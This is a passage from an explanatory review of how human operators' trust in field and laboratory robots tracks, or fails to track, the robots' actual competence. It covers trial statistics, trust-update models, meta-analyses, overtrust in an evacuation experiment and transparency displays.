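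The researchers had predicted that the red object would cause trouble, but people cannot always predict such problems. In the same paper's simulations, changing colours did serious harm in two tasks and little in three others, for no obvious reason. A field site differs from a test site in far more ways than colour. All twelve search missions took place at one site, so they count as a single case when generalising to other sites.

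### What interventions hide

When an operator takes over from a robot, the record does not show whether the robot would have succeeded alone. Suppose an operator supervises 20 runs and takes over in five of them, and all 20 succeed. Alone, the robot might have succeeded in as few as 15, so its success rate without help could be anywhere from 75 to 100 percent. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, since 200 successful runs with 50 takeovers leave it just as wide. Dropping the five assisted runs does not solve the problem either, because the operator took over where the robot looked most likely to fail, so the remaining runs are probably easier.

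The log can also understate a robot's reliability. When an operator's steering makes a robot roll over, as happened in one of the cave runs, the log includes a failure that the robot might have avoided on its own.

Gao and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of runs that the robot completed without help, completed after a retry, or completed with a person's assistance. This prevents people from mistaking assistance for competence, but it does not show what would have happened in the assisted runs without help. An operator could learn how often his worries are justified by leaving the robot alone in a random selection of the cases that worry him, limited to those where a failure would have minor consequences. The watched missions had a similar effect, because the rules did not let the operators choose which problems the robots had to solve alone.

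### When knowing the process helps

In mission 10, a Spot stayed out of a rocky playground, and Operator 1 wanted to know whether it had sensed the danger. He could learn little from the outcome, as some invented figures show. Suppose he began by thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the robot could sense such dangers. Suppose also that a robot with this ability always stays out, and that a robot without it stays out 80 percent of the time because it has other places to explore. Seeing the robot stay out then favours the view that it has the ability by a ratio of 1 to 0.8. By Bayes' rule, this raises the probability from 50 to 56 percent.

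Now suppose he could also see the robot's map, and that it marked the rocks as impassable before the robot turned away. If a robot that senses danger would make that mark 90 percent of the time, and one that does not would make it 5 percent of the time, the mark alone favours the first explanation by 18 to 1 and raises its probability from 50 to 95 percent. The mark would also give him some reason to expect the robot to avoid similar rocks at a site where he had never seen it work.

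Tests of a single component can provide this sort of evidence with little effort. For example, engineers might give the terrain software 299 varied scans of dangerous ground. If it marks all of them as impassable, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of dangers like those. Reaching the same confidence by watching the robot would take 299 encounters with real danger. However, the scans may not resemble the next site, and a robot can fall for reasons unrelated to its map. Gao and colleagues accept component tests for diagnosing faults but hold that only results on the whole task can show that the components work together.

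The kind of information an operator gets about the process matters. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) distinguishes "hard assurances", which are structured evidence that a system works as its designers specified, from "soft assurances", which designers intend to affect users' trust. Hard assurances often mean little to users, so an operator is more likely to see soft ones. A soft assurance might be a message that makes him feel better about the robot without being evidence of anything. The map that marks the rocks is useful because it would look different if the robot had not sensed them.

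Israelsen and Ahmed also argue that when someone delegates a job to a machine, knowing whether it can do the job as intended matters more than knowing exactly how it does it. That seems right as long as the job and the terrain stay the same.

### How many trials robot researchers use

Researchers face the same inference problem when they test learned policies, which are trained programs that turn what a robot senses into actions. Most of this work is on robot arms that repeat a task lasting about a minute. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical evaluation on a real robot has 10 to 60 trials. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with 10 trials and a success rate near one half, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, and it recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

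Many studies still do not follow this advice. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which reported experiments on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 did not give the number of trials. Among the papers that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was 10.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the question.

| What the tester wants to know | Trials needed | Source |
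|---|---|---|
| Is the failure rate below 5 percent, if no trial fails? | 59 | The bound 1 − 0.05^(1/n) |
| Is it below 1 percent, if no trial fails? | 299 | The same bound |
| What is the success rate, to within about 10 points? | About 100 | Abuelsamen |
| Which of two policies is better, if they succeed 28 and 80 percent of the time? | 7 to 14 each | Snyder and colleagues |
| The same, for 56 and 92 percent | 17 to 23 each | Snyder and colleagues |
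| The same, for a gap of 20 points in matched trials | 57 pairs | Abuelsamen |
| The same, for 60 and 70 percent | About 356 each | Gao and colleagues |

(The row for 28 and 80 percent comes from one policy tested in two settings, but the statistics are the same. The figure of 57 pairs assumes that the two policies get different results in 30 percent of pairs. Abuelsamen derived it mathematically and has not tried it on a robot.)

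The low figures in the table come from sequential tests, in which the tester checks the results after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with a conventional test would be invalid, because a tester who keeps checking until the results are favourable will eventually get favourable results. Vincent and colleagues say that their bounds also do not hold if the tester stops as soon as enough trials have gone well. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues avoid this problem by spreading the permitted risk of a false finding over all the points at which the tester might stop. Their method saves many trials when one policy is much better than the other. When two policies succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, the test was inconclusive, and the researchers calculated that they would need a budget of about 500 trials per policy.

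An operator who watches a robot until he feels convinced is also running a sequential test, but without such a correction. If he stops watching after a good run and keeps watching after a bad one, he will tend to stop too early with a robot that has been lucky.

Giving credit for partial progress can also reduce the number of trials needed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compared policies by how much of a task they completed. On real robots, this cut the total number of trials by about 45 percent compared with a fixed 50 trials per policy and task, and in simulation by about 70 percent. The approach suits search missions well because the share of objects found already measures partial progress. Scoring each mission from 0 to 16 keeps more information than calling it a success or a failure, and the mission still counts as one trial. However, the method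 requires independent trials, and missions with the same robots on the same course are only partly independent.

Simulation could supply extra trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine many simulated trials with a few real ones and still draw valid conclusions about the real robot. The reduction in real trials may be modest. Abuelsamen reports that pairing the two can replace up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

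A hundred half-hour missions with a field robot would take 50 hours of searching, not counting repairs and course setup. The operators in Brisbane watched a combined three hours. An operator is unlikely to see enough missions to establish a robot's success rate by watching alone, so trust that rests only on watching should stay tentative for a long time.

### Models of how trust changes

Many studies suggest that bad events affect attitudes more than good ones do. The Beta rule can be modified to represent this by having a success add a weight w to a, and a failure add a larger weight v to b. Trust is still a / (a + b). Setting w = v = 1 gives the rule an ideal observer would follow.

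In a different kind of model, trust moves a fixed fraction, k, of the way towards the latest outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If T is trust before a run, trust afterwards is T + k × (outcome − T).

The table shows all three rules applied to the same five runs. Each rule starts at 0.50. The second rule makes failures count 1.5 times as much as successes, and the third uses k = 0.2. These values are only for illustration.

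| Run | Outcome | Equal weights | Failures count 1.5 times | Fixed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Success | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 4 | Success | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 5 | Success | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The rules give similar estimates after five runs but diverge over a longer period. A person who gives failures extra weight never reaches the right estimate, however long they watch. If a robot succeeds 70 percent of the time, the second rule settles at 0.61, so the person permanently undertrusts it. This may still lead to sensible behaviour if failures have serious consequences, but it is clearer to estimate the failure rate correctly and then decide how much risk is acceptable.

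Under both Beta rules, each run matters less as experience builds up, and the order of the runs makes no difference. Under the fixed-fraction rule, recent runs always matter most, so one failure after 100 successes cuts trust by a fifth. That looks like an overreaction if the robot's competence is constant, but it is much more reasonable if competence can change, as it did when the software in the search missions improved. Suppose an operator sees an old version succeed in 60 of 100 runs and then a new version succeed in 18 of 20. If all runs count equally, the operator's trust rises only to 0.65, which is far too low for the new version. An ideal observer would discount the old runs, and to that extent would behave more like someone following the fixed-fraction rule.

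All these rules reduce trust to one number that depends only on outcomes. Israelsen and Ahmed object that trust has several dimensions and cannot be measured objectively as a single quantity. An operator's trust can also change because of what a colleague tells him. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) mentions, in its literature review, a 2024 model by Guo, Yang and Shi that covers both direct and indirect experience of robots in teams with several people.

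Models of trust over long periods may need to include more than the robot's record of successes and failures. Kalluri reports that de Visser and colleagues proposed in 2020 that people and robots build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill from past dealings, which helps to predict how well trust will match competence over time. If so, two operators who have seen the same number of failures might react differently to the next one because one has more goodwill towards the robot.

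### A simulated team of people and robots

Kalluri also built a simulation in which people and robots follow simple rules and trust develops from their encounters. In each of five scenarios, five simulated people worked with five robots for 2,000 steps, equivalent to about 33 hours. Trust could range from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over 50 repetitions.

| Scenario | Robot reliability (%) | Starting trust | Final trust | Tasks that succeeded (%) |
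|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 50 | 59 | 51 |
| Trust recovery | 90 | 20 | 38 | 64 |
| High workload | 70 | 50 | 61 | 51 |
| Unreliable robot | 40 | 70 | 73 | 33 |
| Optimal | 82 | 50 | 63 | 57 |

The simulated people ended up trusting the least reliable robots most and the most reliable robots least. Kalluri takes this as a sign that long work with unreliable machines can inflate trust. A simpler explanation is that their initial trust followed the same order. Those who began at 70 finished highest, those who began at 20 finished lowest, and the three groups that began at 50 finished in between. When Kalluri varied only reliability, people trusted the more reliable robots more, with a correlation of 0.59. The scenarios show that, under these rules, 33 hours of experience is too little to overcome a poor first estimate.

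Trust in the unreliable robots rose, even though two thirds of the tasks in that scenario failed and Kalluri set failures to affect trust 1.5 times as much as successes. If trust had depended on outcomes alone, the losses should have been two to three times as large as the gains, but they were only about half as large. Something other than success must have been raising trust. It was most likely the status messages that robots send to people nearby, since people in the simulation trusted robots more when the robots communicated more. Kalluri does not print the equation for updating trust, so the size of each effect is hard to check.

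Kalluri suggests that failures were too rare for their extra weight to show. That explanation works for robots that are 90 percent reliable, but not for robots that fail more often than they succeed. His other suggestion, that the simulated people had ways of regaining trust after a failure, fits the unreliable robots better. It also means the result depends on how strongly he made those ways of regaining trust act.

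Other results follow even more directly from the design. A robot's reliability setting determines its chance of completing a task, so reliability accounted for most of the variation in task success (93 percent) when Kalluri varied it alone. The team with the least trust was the most productive because it had the best robots. Kalluri partly credits their transparency, but in his own tests transparency had almost no effect on how many tasks succeeded.

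Kalluri checked the model against a 2021 meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues. Four of the model's eight correlations fell within the published ranges, and its ranking of the eight influences by strength roughly matched the meta-analysis. However, he had tuned the rate at which trust grows to results from the same meta-analysis, so the agreement is weaker support than a match with fresh data would be.

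His measure of how poorly trust matches the robots' performance also depends on what trust is compared with. The figures he reports are close to the gap between final trust and the reliability setting, which is about 52 points in the trust recovery scenario and 33 in the unreliable one. Comparing final trust with the share of tasks that succeeded gives gaps of 26 and 40 points instead, which makes the unreliable scenario the worse of the two.

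## Laboratory experiments on success, failure and trust

In a laboratory, researchers can choose when a robot will fail, then compare people who saw it fail with people who did not. The Brisbane missions did not allow this, because the robots' performance depended on the course and on luck. However, most laboratory participants are students or other volunteers who are new to the robot, and its failures rarely have serious consequences for them.

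### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies. For *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) collected 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten had usable data on correlations between trust and some other factor, and eleven on differences in trust between experimental groups. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. The difference between two groups, d, is measured in standard deviations, so it shows how far apart the groups are compared with how much individuals vary.

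The table gives the averages, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Influence on trust | Average correlation (r) | Average difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| The robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| The robot's performance only | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| The robot's attributes only | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| The environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

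Performance here includes reliability, failure rates and false alarms. Attributes include the robot's personality, how human it looks and how close it comes to people. A difference of 0.71 standard deviations means that a typical person given the better robot trusts it more than about 76 percent of people given the worse robot trust theirs.

Hancock and colleagues conclude that a robot's performance influences trust more than anything else they examined. They had little evidence. Only two experiments had varied performance, though their effects were about the same size. The five correlations between performance and trust averaged 0.34 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.66. The published confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.43, is about as narrow as it would be if all 607 participants had been in a single study. An interval that allowed for the differences between studies would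 include zero.

An update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2020), kept the three broad sources of influence and found significant factors in each. These included characteristics of the person, for which the earlier analysis had found little evidence.

In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) pooled 36 effects from 21 studies published between 2011 and 2020. After they removed four outliers, the average effect was 0.33 standard deviations. They sorted the studies by what made people vulnerable, such as sharing personal information with a robot or standing near a large one. The average was highest, at 0.49, where people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was. They therefore advise researchers to focus on improving robots' performance in such situations.

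That advice goes beyond their evidence. The differences between the categories were not statistically significant, and most studies in the top category did not vary competence. They compared, for example, a robot with a tablet, or one voice with another. The study closest to a test of performance compared an algorithm that learned with one that did not. Its effect, 3.03, was the largest in the set and one of the four outliers.

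These averages only compare one group's trust with another's, so even a much larger set of studies would not show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose one robot succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and people rate their trust from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 14 points. Average ratings of 90 and 80 would give a d of 0.71, and so would ratings of 50 and 40. If the ratings are read as expected success rates, people in the first case trust the worse robot far too much, and people in the second trust the better robot far too little. Hancock and colleagues called for comparisons of what people believe about robots with what the robots can do. They also noted that nearly all the studies had measured trust only once, with a questionnaire after the interaction.

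### The timing of failures

In more recent experiments, participants report their trust several times. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery robot was 65.3 before it did anything, rose 11.2 points to 76.5 after it succeeded, and fell 19.5 points to 57.0 after a scripted failure.

An ideal observer that counts successes and failures equally could produce nearly the same ratings, so they need not show that people give failures extra weight. If the ratings are read as percentages, the Beta rule from the previous section with starting values of a = 1.37 and b = 0.73 gives an expectation of 65.3 percent. One success raises this to 76.5 percent, and one failure then lowers it to 57.8 percent, less than a point from the observed average. The fall is larger than the rise because the estimate started high, which left the success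 less room to raise it than the failure had to lower it. The fit supports the rule only weakly, because the starting values could be chosen to match the first two ratings, leaving only the third as a test. The robot also displayed a glad expression when it succeeded, which may account for some of the rise.

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, summarise an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which trust fell more sharply when a robot began to fail after a good start than when it failed throughout. They take this to mean that violated expectations reduce trust more than low expectations do. The drop may also be larger because people who trust a robot more have more trust to lose. Under the fixed-fraction rule with k = 0.2, one failure lowers trust of 0.9 by 0.18 but trust of 0.4 by only 0.08.

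Early failures may do more lasting harm to trust, however. According to Manor and colleagues, Xu and Howard found that robots that performed well at the beginning usually kept people's trust, while initial errors led to a persistent decline. Neither rule predicts this, since neither gives early events extra weight. Perhaps a first impression affects how people interpret what they see next, so that they attribute a later success to luck.

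*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 experiment in which Desai and colleagues let operators switch between full autonomy and assisted driving. Operators took longer to return to autonomy after reliability recovered than they had taken to leave it. This delay can be sound reasoning. Suppose a robot succeeds 90 percent of the time when it works properly and 30 percent when something is wrong. A failure is then seven times as likely from the faulty robot, while a success is only three times as likely from the working one, so an operator would need nearly two successes to offset the evidence of one failure.

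Chiou and colleagues also mention a model by Yang and colleagues in which trust rises or falls exponentially, depending on the robot's reliability and the user's initial expectations. The fixed-fraction rule produces a similar curve when averaged over many runs.

The kind of error matters as well as its timing. Manor and colleagues cite work by Salem and colleagues in which cognitive mistakes, such as forgetting a person's preferences, hurt people's opinion of a robot more than imprecise navigation did. If the same holds for search robots, an operator might forgive a stumble more readily than a return to a room the robot had already searched, even if the stumble put the mission at greater risk.

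### From one task to another

An operator who has watched a robot climb stairs still has to decide how far to trust it on rubble. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) examined how watching a robot do some tasks affects people's trust in it to do others. Their 32 participants first sorted twelve tasks by type and difficulty, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the robot to do three of them. They then watched it either succeed or fail at two other tasks, which matched each other in type and difficulty, and rated the original three again. In one version, the robot was a mobile machine with an arm that fetched household objects or moved around a mock apartment, and in the other it was a simulated car that parked or drove in traffic.

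Trust transferred mainly to similar tasks. In the household version, people's trust in the robot on a new task differed from their trust on the task they had watched by 0.28 points when the new task was of the same type and by 1.78 points when it was of the other type. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle of soda trusted it with a can of chips because the two had similar shapes.

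Success at a difficult task also raised trust in easier tasks more than success at an easy task raised trust in harder ones. In the driving version, the gap was 1.25 points from a difficult task to an easier one and 2.43 points in the other direction. The results after failures were less clear, but there were hints that distrust spreads more readily to harder tasks.

The experiment could not show whether these inferences were correct, because the researchers had programmed every success and failure beforehand, so the robot had no particular level of skill at the tasks people did not see. The inferences are sensible if tasks that look alike to people also require similar abilities from the robot, but this is often untrue. For example, the arm that Vincent and colleagues taught to pour ice mostly failed once there was a second red object on the table, though most people would call that the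 same task. Judging difficulty is no more reliable, since a person may find a smooth glass wall and a brick wall equally easy to avoid, while a robot's laser can miss the glass.

An observer might learn from a robot's record both how capable it is and what it is trying to do, such as whether it prefers safe or risky targets. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) separated the two in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. In an online game, 200 people supervised a simulated drone that they believed to be a robot. They saw it search for targets in five scenarios, and decided each time whether to let it choose its own location or give up points to take over. They then made the same kind of decision about mapping and fire-fighting, without seeing the outcomes.

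Participants judged the drone's capability and its risk tolerance separately when generalising from one task to another. Their estimates of its capability changed less between searching and mapping, which both involved taking photographs, than between searching and fire-fighting. Their estimates of its risk tolerance changed less between searching and fire-fighting, which involved similar choices about risk, than between searching and mapping. The differences were small, at 3 and 6 points on a 100-point scale.

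For anyone who watches field robots, the most useful result is that many participants mistook a weak, cautious drone for a highly capable one. At the end, participants chose one of four descriptions of the drone they had supervised. Of those who had the weak, cautious drone, 52.5 percent described it correctly and 32.5 percent took it for a highly capable one. Among another 200 people, who believed a human player was choosing the locations, 62.5 percent of those with the same drone made that mistake. Xie and colleagues suggest that the cautious drone succeeded more often because it chose easier locations. A robot that avoids hard ground can therefore build up a good record without being good at crossing it. Operator 1 had much the same problem with the Spot that stayed out of the rocky playground in Brisbane.

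Overall trust combined with people's estimates of the drone's capability and risk-taking predicted the decision to delegate better than overall trust alone. Participants who liked risk tended to delegate to a drone they thought took risks, while cautious participants did the opposite. People who believed they were working with a human reported more trust but did not delegate significantly more often.

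Trust gained on one task can also carry over to another and change how often people intervene. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people could intervene while a robot handled bottles, a can and a glass. A version of the robot that planned for their trust began with the bottles and left the glass until last. People never intervened over the can with this version, and they intervened over the glass 71 percent less often than with a version that did not plan for trust. Handling the bottles first did not make the robot any better at handling the glass, so a designer could use the same order to reduce interventions just as much with a robot that tended to drop glasses.

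### Following a robot that has just got lost

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, people followed a robot during a fire alarm although they had reason to doubt it. Paul Robinette and colleagues ran the experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

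The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke with its lights on and its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. In the main experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly.

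Further tests with other kinds of failure brought the total to 42 people. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. In the further tests alone, 11 of 16 people followed it. In some of these tests, an experimenter told the volunteers that the robot had broken down. Only errors during the emergency made people question the robot, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

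All thirteen people followed the robot, but thirteen is a small sample. By the formula for a clean record in the previous section, this result would be unsurprising even if as many as 21 percent of people would refuse to follow a robot with such a history. However, if observed performance had strongly affected what people did, at least some of the thirteen would probably have left by the marked exit.

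The realistic setting seems to have made a difference. Georgia Tech reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes earlier. The researchers had also used virtual mazes, which Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) describe as a way to simulate an evacuation in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. The researchers suggest that the results differed because the robot became an authority figure for people who had little time to think.

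Several other explanations would make the result less alarming, and the researchers raised some of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The volunteers may have realised they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. Each of these would explain why someone followed the robot without believing that it knew the way. Most of the volunteers were also students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The experiment recorded whether people relied on the robot, and the US Patriot crews had shown that people can rely on a system they have reason to doubt.

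Some volunteers may also have seen finding a conference room and finding a fire exit as different tasks. A robot that failed at the first might still have the exits stored in its memory or receive directions from the building's alarm system. The volunteers had no evidence of this, but the label on the robot's side suggested it. The assumption is harder to defend for people who had heard that the robot was broken.

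The marked doorway in the 2016 experiment gave everyone an alternative to following the robot, but it drew less attention than the robot did. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which the robot pointed one way while groups of people ran towards a different exit. Most participants followed the crowd. Whether people follow an emergency robot therefore depends on what is happening around them, and its influence in a building full of other evacuees could be much weaker than the 2016 result suggests.

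*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says that such experiments are difficult and expensive to repeat, and that earlier work left many factors unexplored. It proposes having people experience the emergency through a headset. This makes it cheaper to vary the robot's record or the number of exits, but participants know that the emergency is not real.

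Unlike these volunteers, field operators usually have long experience with their robots, and the robots' choices do not put the operators' own lives at risk. But operators also decide under time pressure, and the volunteers' behaviour suggests that people under pressure give much more weight to a current failure than to an earlier one.

### Attentive robots

People may also trust a robot because of how it interacts with them. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), 21 people worked with three versions of a robot that handled eggs. Versions B and C each dropped one. At least five participants tried to help the robot or catch the egg. These participants all later chose version C over the others and gave some of the highest satisfaction scores. Unlike A and B, C could respond to people, which may have mattered more to these participants than the dropped egg.

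Manor and colleagues tested the effect of a robot's attentiveness separately from that of its competence. Eighty students took turns with a four-legged robot to search an outdoor area, 30 metres square, for cubes that carried the key to a code. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. The competent version found useful cubes, while the incompetent one found only one useful cube and otherwise failed or went to useless ones. The attentive version followed each student around, danced when the student found a useful cube and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive one kept its distance and did not react.

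The researchers then gave the students nine visual puzzles with four possible answers each. The robot walked to its suggested answer first. It was right on the easy puzzles and wrong on five of the harder ones, and the researchers counted how often students chose the same wrong answer. Students copied the robot least if it had been incompetent and inattentive during the earlier search. If it had been incompetent but attentive, they copied it about as often, and rated their trust in it about as highly, as students whose robot had been competent.

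The students had noticed the mistakes. On a nine-point scale, they rated the competent robots at 7.03 for competence and the incompetent ones at 5.5, averaged over attentive and inattentive versions. In interviews, 68 percent of those with the incompetent, attentive robot still expressed high trust, and one explained that "it made me feel that I could count on it". Others compared its mistakes with their own.

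Each group had only 20 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the attentive, incompetent robot and the competent ones. But the comparison between the two incompetent robots does show that behaviour unrelated to finding cubes can change trust and reliance. The competent robots also led students to copy wrong answers to puzzles, even though the robots had shown competence only at searching and the researchers had said they might make mistakes. Unlike in the experiment by Soh and colleagues, the robot's performance on the new task was known, and the trust students carried over from the old task was unwarranted.

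*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* found a more limited effect. After the scripted failure, the robot apologised. Its expressions made people feel better about the interaction and restored some of their trust, but only partly repaired their beliefs about its reliability. People also became less willing to give the robot another task after as few as two errors. Participants aged 18 to 24 reacted most strongly to both success and failure, and soon lost the trust that the apology had restored. The restored trust lasted longer among those aged 25 to 30.

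Together, the two studies suggest that answers to "do you trust this robot?" can reflect both how competent people think the robot is and how much they enjoy its company. The search robots in Brisbane did nothing to make their operators like them, so liking probably had less influence on those operators' trust.

### Practice and first encounters

Trust often rises as people get used to a robot, and it can be hard to tell whether they are learning about its competence or just becoming more comfortable. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021), 15 people carried a table with a robot designed to help older people with heavy loads. Their trust rose after they succeeded, but there was no comparison group whose robot failed, so the rise could have come partly from finding that the robot was not frightening.

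Chiou and colleagues tracked trust over five trials of a simulated search. Twenty people each guided a wheeled robot to a victim and back. They could drive it or let it navigate by itself. For half of them, the robot could also take over or hand back control when it detected poor progress. In every trial, false laser readings disturbed the robot's navigation for 30 seconds, and a mental rotation task distracted the operator for another 30 seconds.

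Average trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5 among operators who shared the decision about when to switch with the robot, and from 4.35 to 4.55 among those who decided alone. Only the first increase was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that sharing control builds trust faster, since the increases differ by only 0.1 points. Ratings also started close to the maximum, which left little room for them to rise. All participants had already had 20 to 25 minutes of training, when most of their trust may have formed.

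Operators' confidence in themselves rose more than their trust in the robot. In the group that shared control, self-confidence rose from 3.75 to 4.5. Operators in that group who thought that they and the robot understood each other well finished sooner and switched modes less often. Trust in the robot did not correlate with finishing time or mode switching. If the same were true of field operators, teaching them how a robot decides might reduce needless interventions more than raising their trust would.

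In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) studied "swift trust", the provisional trust that people extend to new teammates when a job has to start before the team can practise. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to work with two small wheeled robots, inspecting a room in Bristol for imaginary gas leaks. Participants used a tablet to call a robot for the checks that needed one. For half the participants, the robots stopped answering for three minutes.

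By the end of the experiment, trust was significantly lower among people who had lost contact with the robots. They sent about 35 messages on average, compared with about 12 for the others, and did more checks alone. But losing contact had no significant effect on how many joint checks they completed. Many resumed joint checks once the robots responded again, so their reliance recovered better than their trust. One participant said they would return only to "half trust" because they knew a robot could cut out again.

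The tablet had warned of a possible communications problem, and the robots continued along their own inspection route, still able to inspect pipes. Yet several participants called them rude or selfish. Others first gave a technical explanation but came to doubt the robots' integrity after repeated calls went unanswered. Robots routinely lose contact underground, so an operator who reacted this way would come to distrust a robot because of faults in the radio network. The distrust would be partly justified, since a robot that cannot answer is less useful, but it should not extend to how well the robot drives.

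The interviews also show that people arrived with assumptions about the robots. One participant trusted them on the assumption that the university would not invite people to use machines that might fail. The same assumption may have increased trust in the robot in the evacuation experiment. It could persist in a real fire, because people might assume that the building's owner had tested its emergency robots. Some participants also misjudged what they saw, insisting that one robot was much faster than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

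### Watching compared with operating

These experiments differ in whether people only watched the robot or worked with it. Soh and colleagues' participants watched, while Chiou and colleagues' participants operated the robot. Hancock and colleagues pooled both kinds of study, so their averages cannot separate the two. Comparing results across studies does not help much either, because the robots, tasks and questions all differed.

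*HARPS* (2021) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested different ways for people to help a robot plan and sense its surroundings. Its 36 participants gave an average trust rating of 4.03 when they used an active and a passive mode together, and 3.47 with the passive mode alone. The researchers had predicted that more interaction would bring more trust, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Even the passive mode involved some interaction, so no participant only watched. Trust showed no clear relationship with participants' accuracy.

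This seems to conflict with the account from Brisbane, where Robinson and colleagues report that operators had been learning to trust the autonomy over time, and that watching it search courses they had already completed sped the process up. But watching and operating could affect trust in different ways. Operating a robot makes people more involved, which may raise trust, while watching lets them see how the robot copes with trouble that an operator would have cut short, which raises trust if the robot copes well. The Brisbane operators were already very involved but had little experience of leaving the robots alone.

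An experiment could separate the effect of controlling a robot from the effect of seeing how it performs. One group would operate a robot, and each person in a second group would watch a recording of one operator's session, with the same camera images and map. Both groups would have the same evidence about the robot, so any difference in trust would come from being in control. A third group would watch the robot do the same task without interventions. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much people learn from seeing whether a robot can recover from problems on its own. The experiment would also need robots of different competence, because greater trust shows that people have learned something useful only if the robot is competent enough to justify it.

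## Experiments on transparency and explanation

In most of the laboratory experiments on success and failure, people could see what a robot did but not why. Other researchers have shown people the robot's reasons, plans or confidence as well. More trust is not always better, so a useful display should raise trust in a capable robot and lower it in a poor one, or help people see when a robot is about to fail.

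### Three levels of transparency

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model sorts what a robot can show into three levels. Level 1 is the robot's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 is the reasoning behind its choices, including the features of the environment that help or hinder the robot. Level 3 is its predictions and how uncertain they are. Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the model in 2014, building on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next.

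Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, applied the model to a small ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. In their hypothetical patrol, mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead, and the robot alerts a soldier to an alternative path protected by a rock ledge. A Level 1 display would show the robot's position and its new route. Level 2 would add the shelled area and the ledge, so the soldier could see why the route had changed. Level 3 would add the robot's expected progress along the new path and its estimated chance of getting through.

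To test such displays, the researchers had 45 students monitor a simulated robot, shown as an icon moving along a path on a map. One group saw only the robot's status. A second group also saw the areas that helped or hindered it, and a third saw its projected status and uncertainty as well. On one trust questionnaire, only the second group's ratings rose between the start and the end. The displays made no significant difference to workload or to how well students answered questions about the situation. With only about 15 students in each group, the experiment may have missed effects smaller than about one standard deviation, but its results do not support the idea that each extra level of information increases trust.

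Later studies of the squad robot found a more consistent pattern. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, summarise them as showing that people trust the robot more, and think it more intelligent and more like a person, when it communicates more about its goals, motives, expected outcomes and uncertainty. A display of goals and forecasts is not evidence that a robot resembles a person, so some of the extra trust may have had little to do with the robot's competence.

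### When a transparent robot makes mistakes

Most early research used machines that never made mistakes, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). With a faultless robot, any rise in trust looks like an improvement, so these experiments cannot show whether transparency makes trust more accurate.

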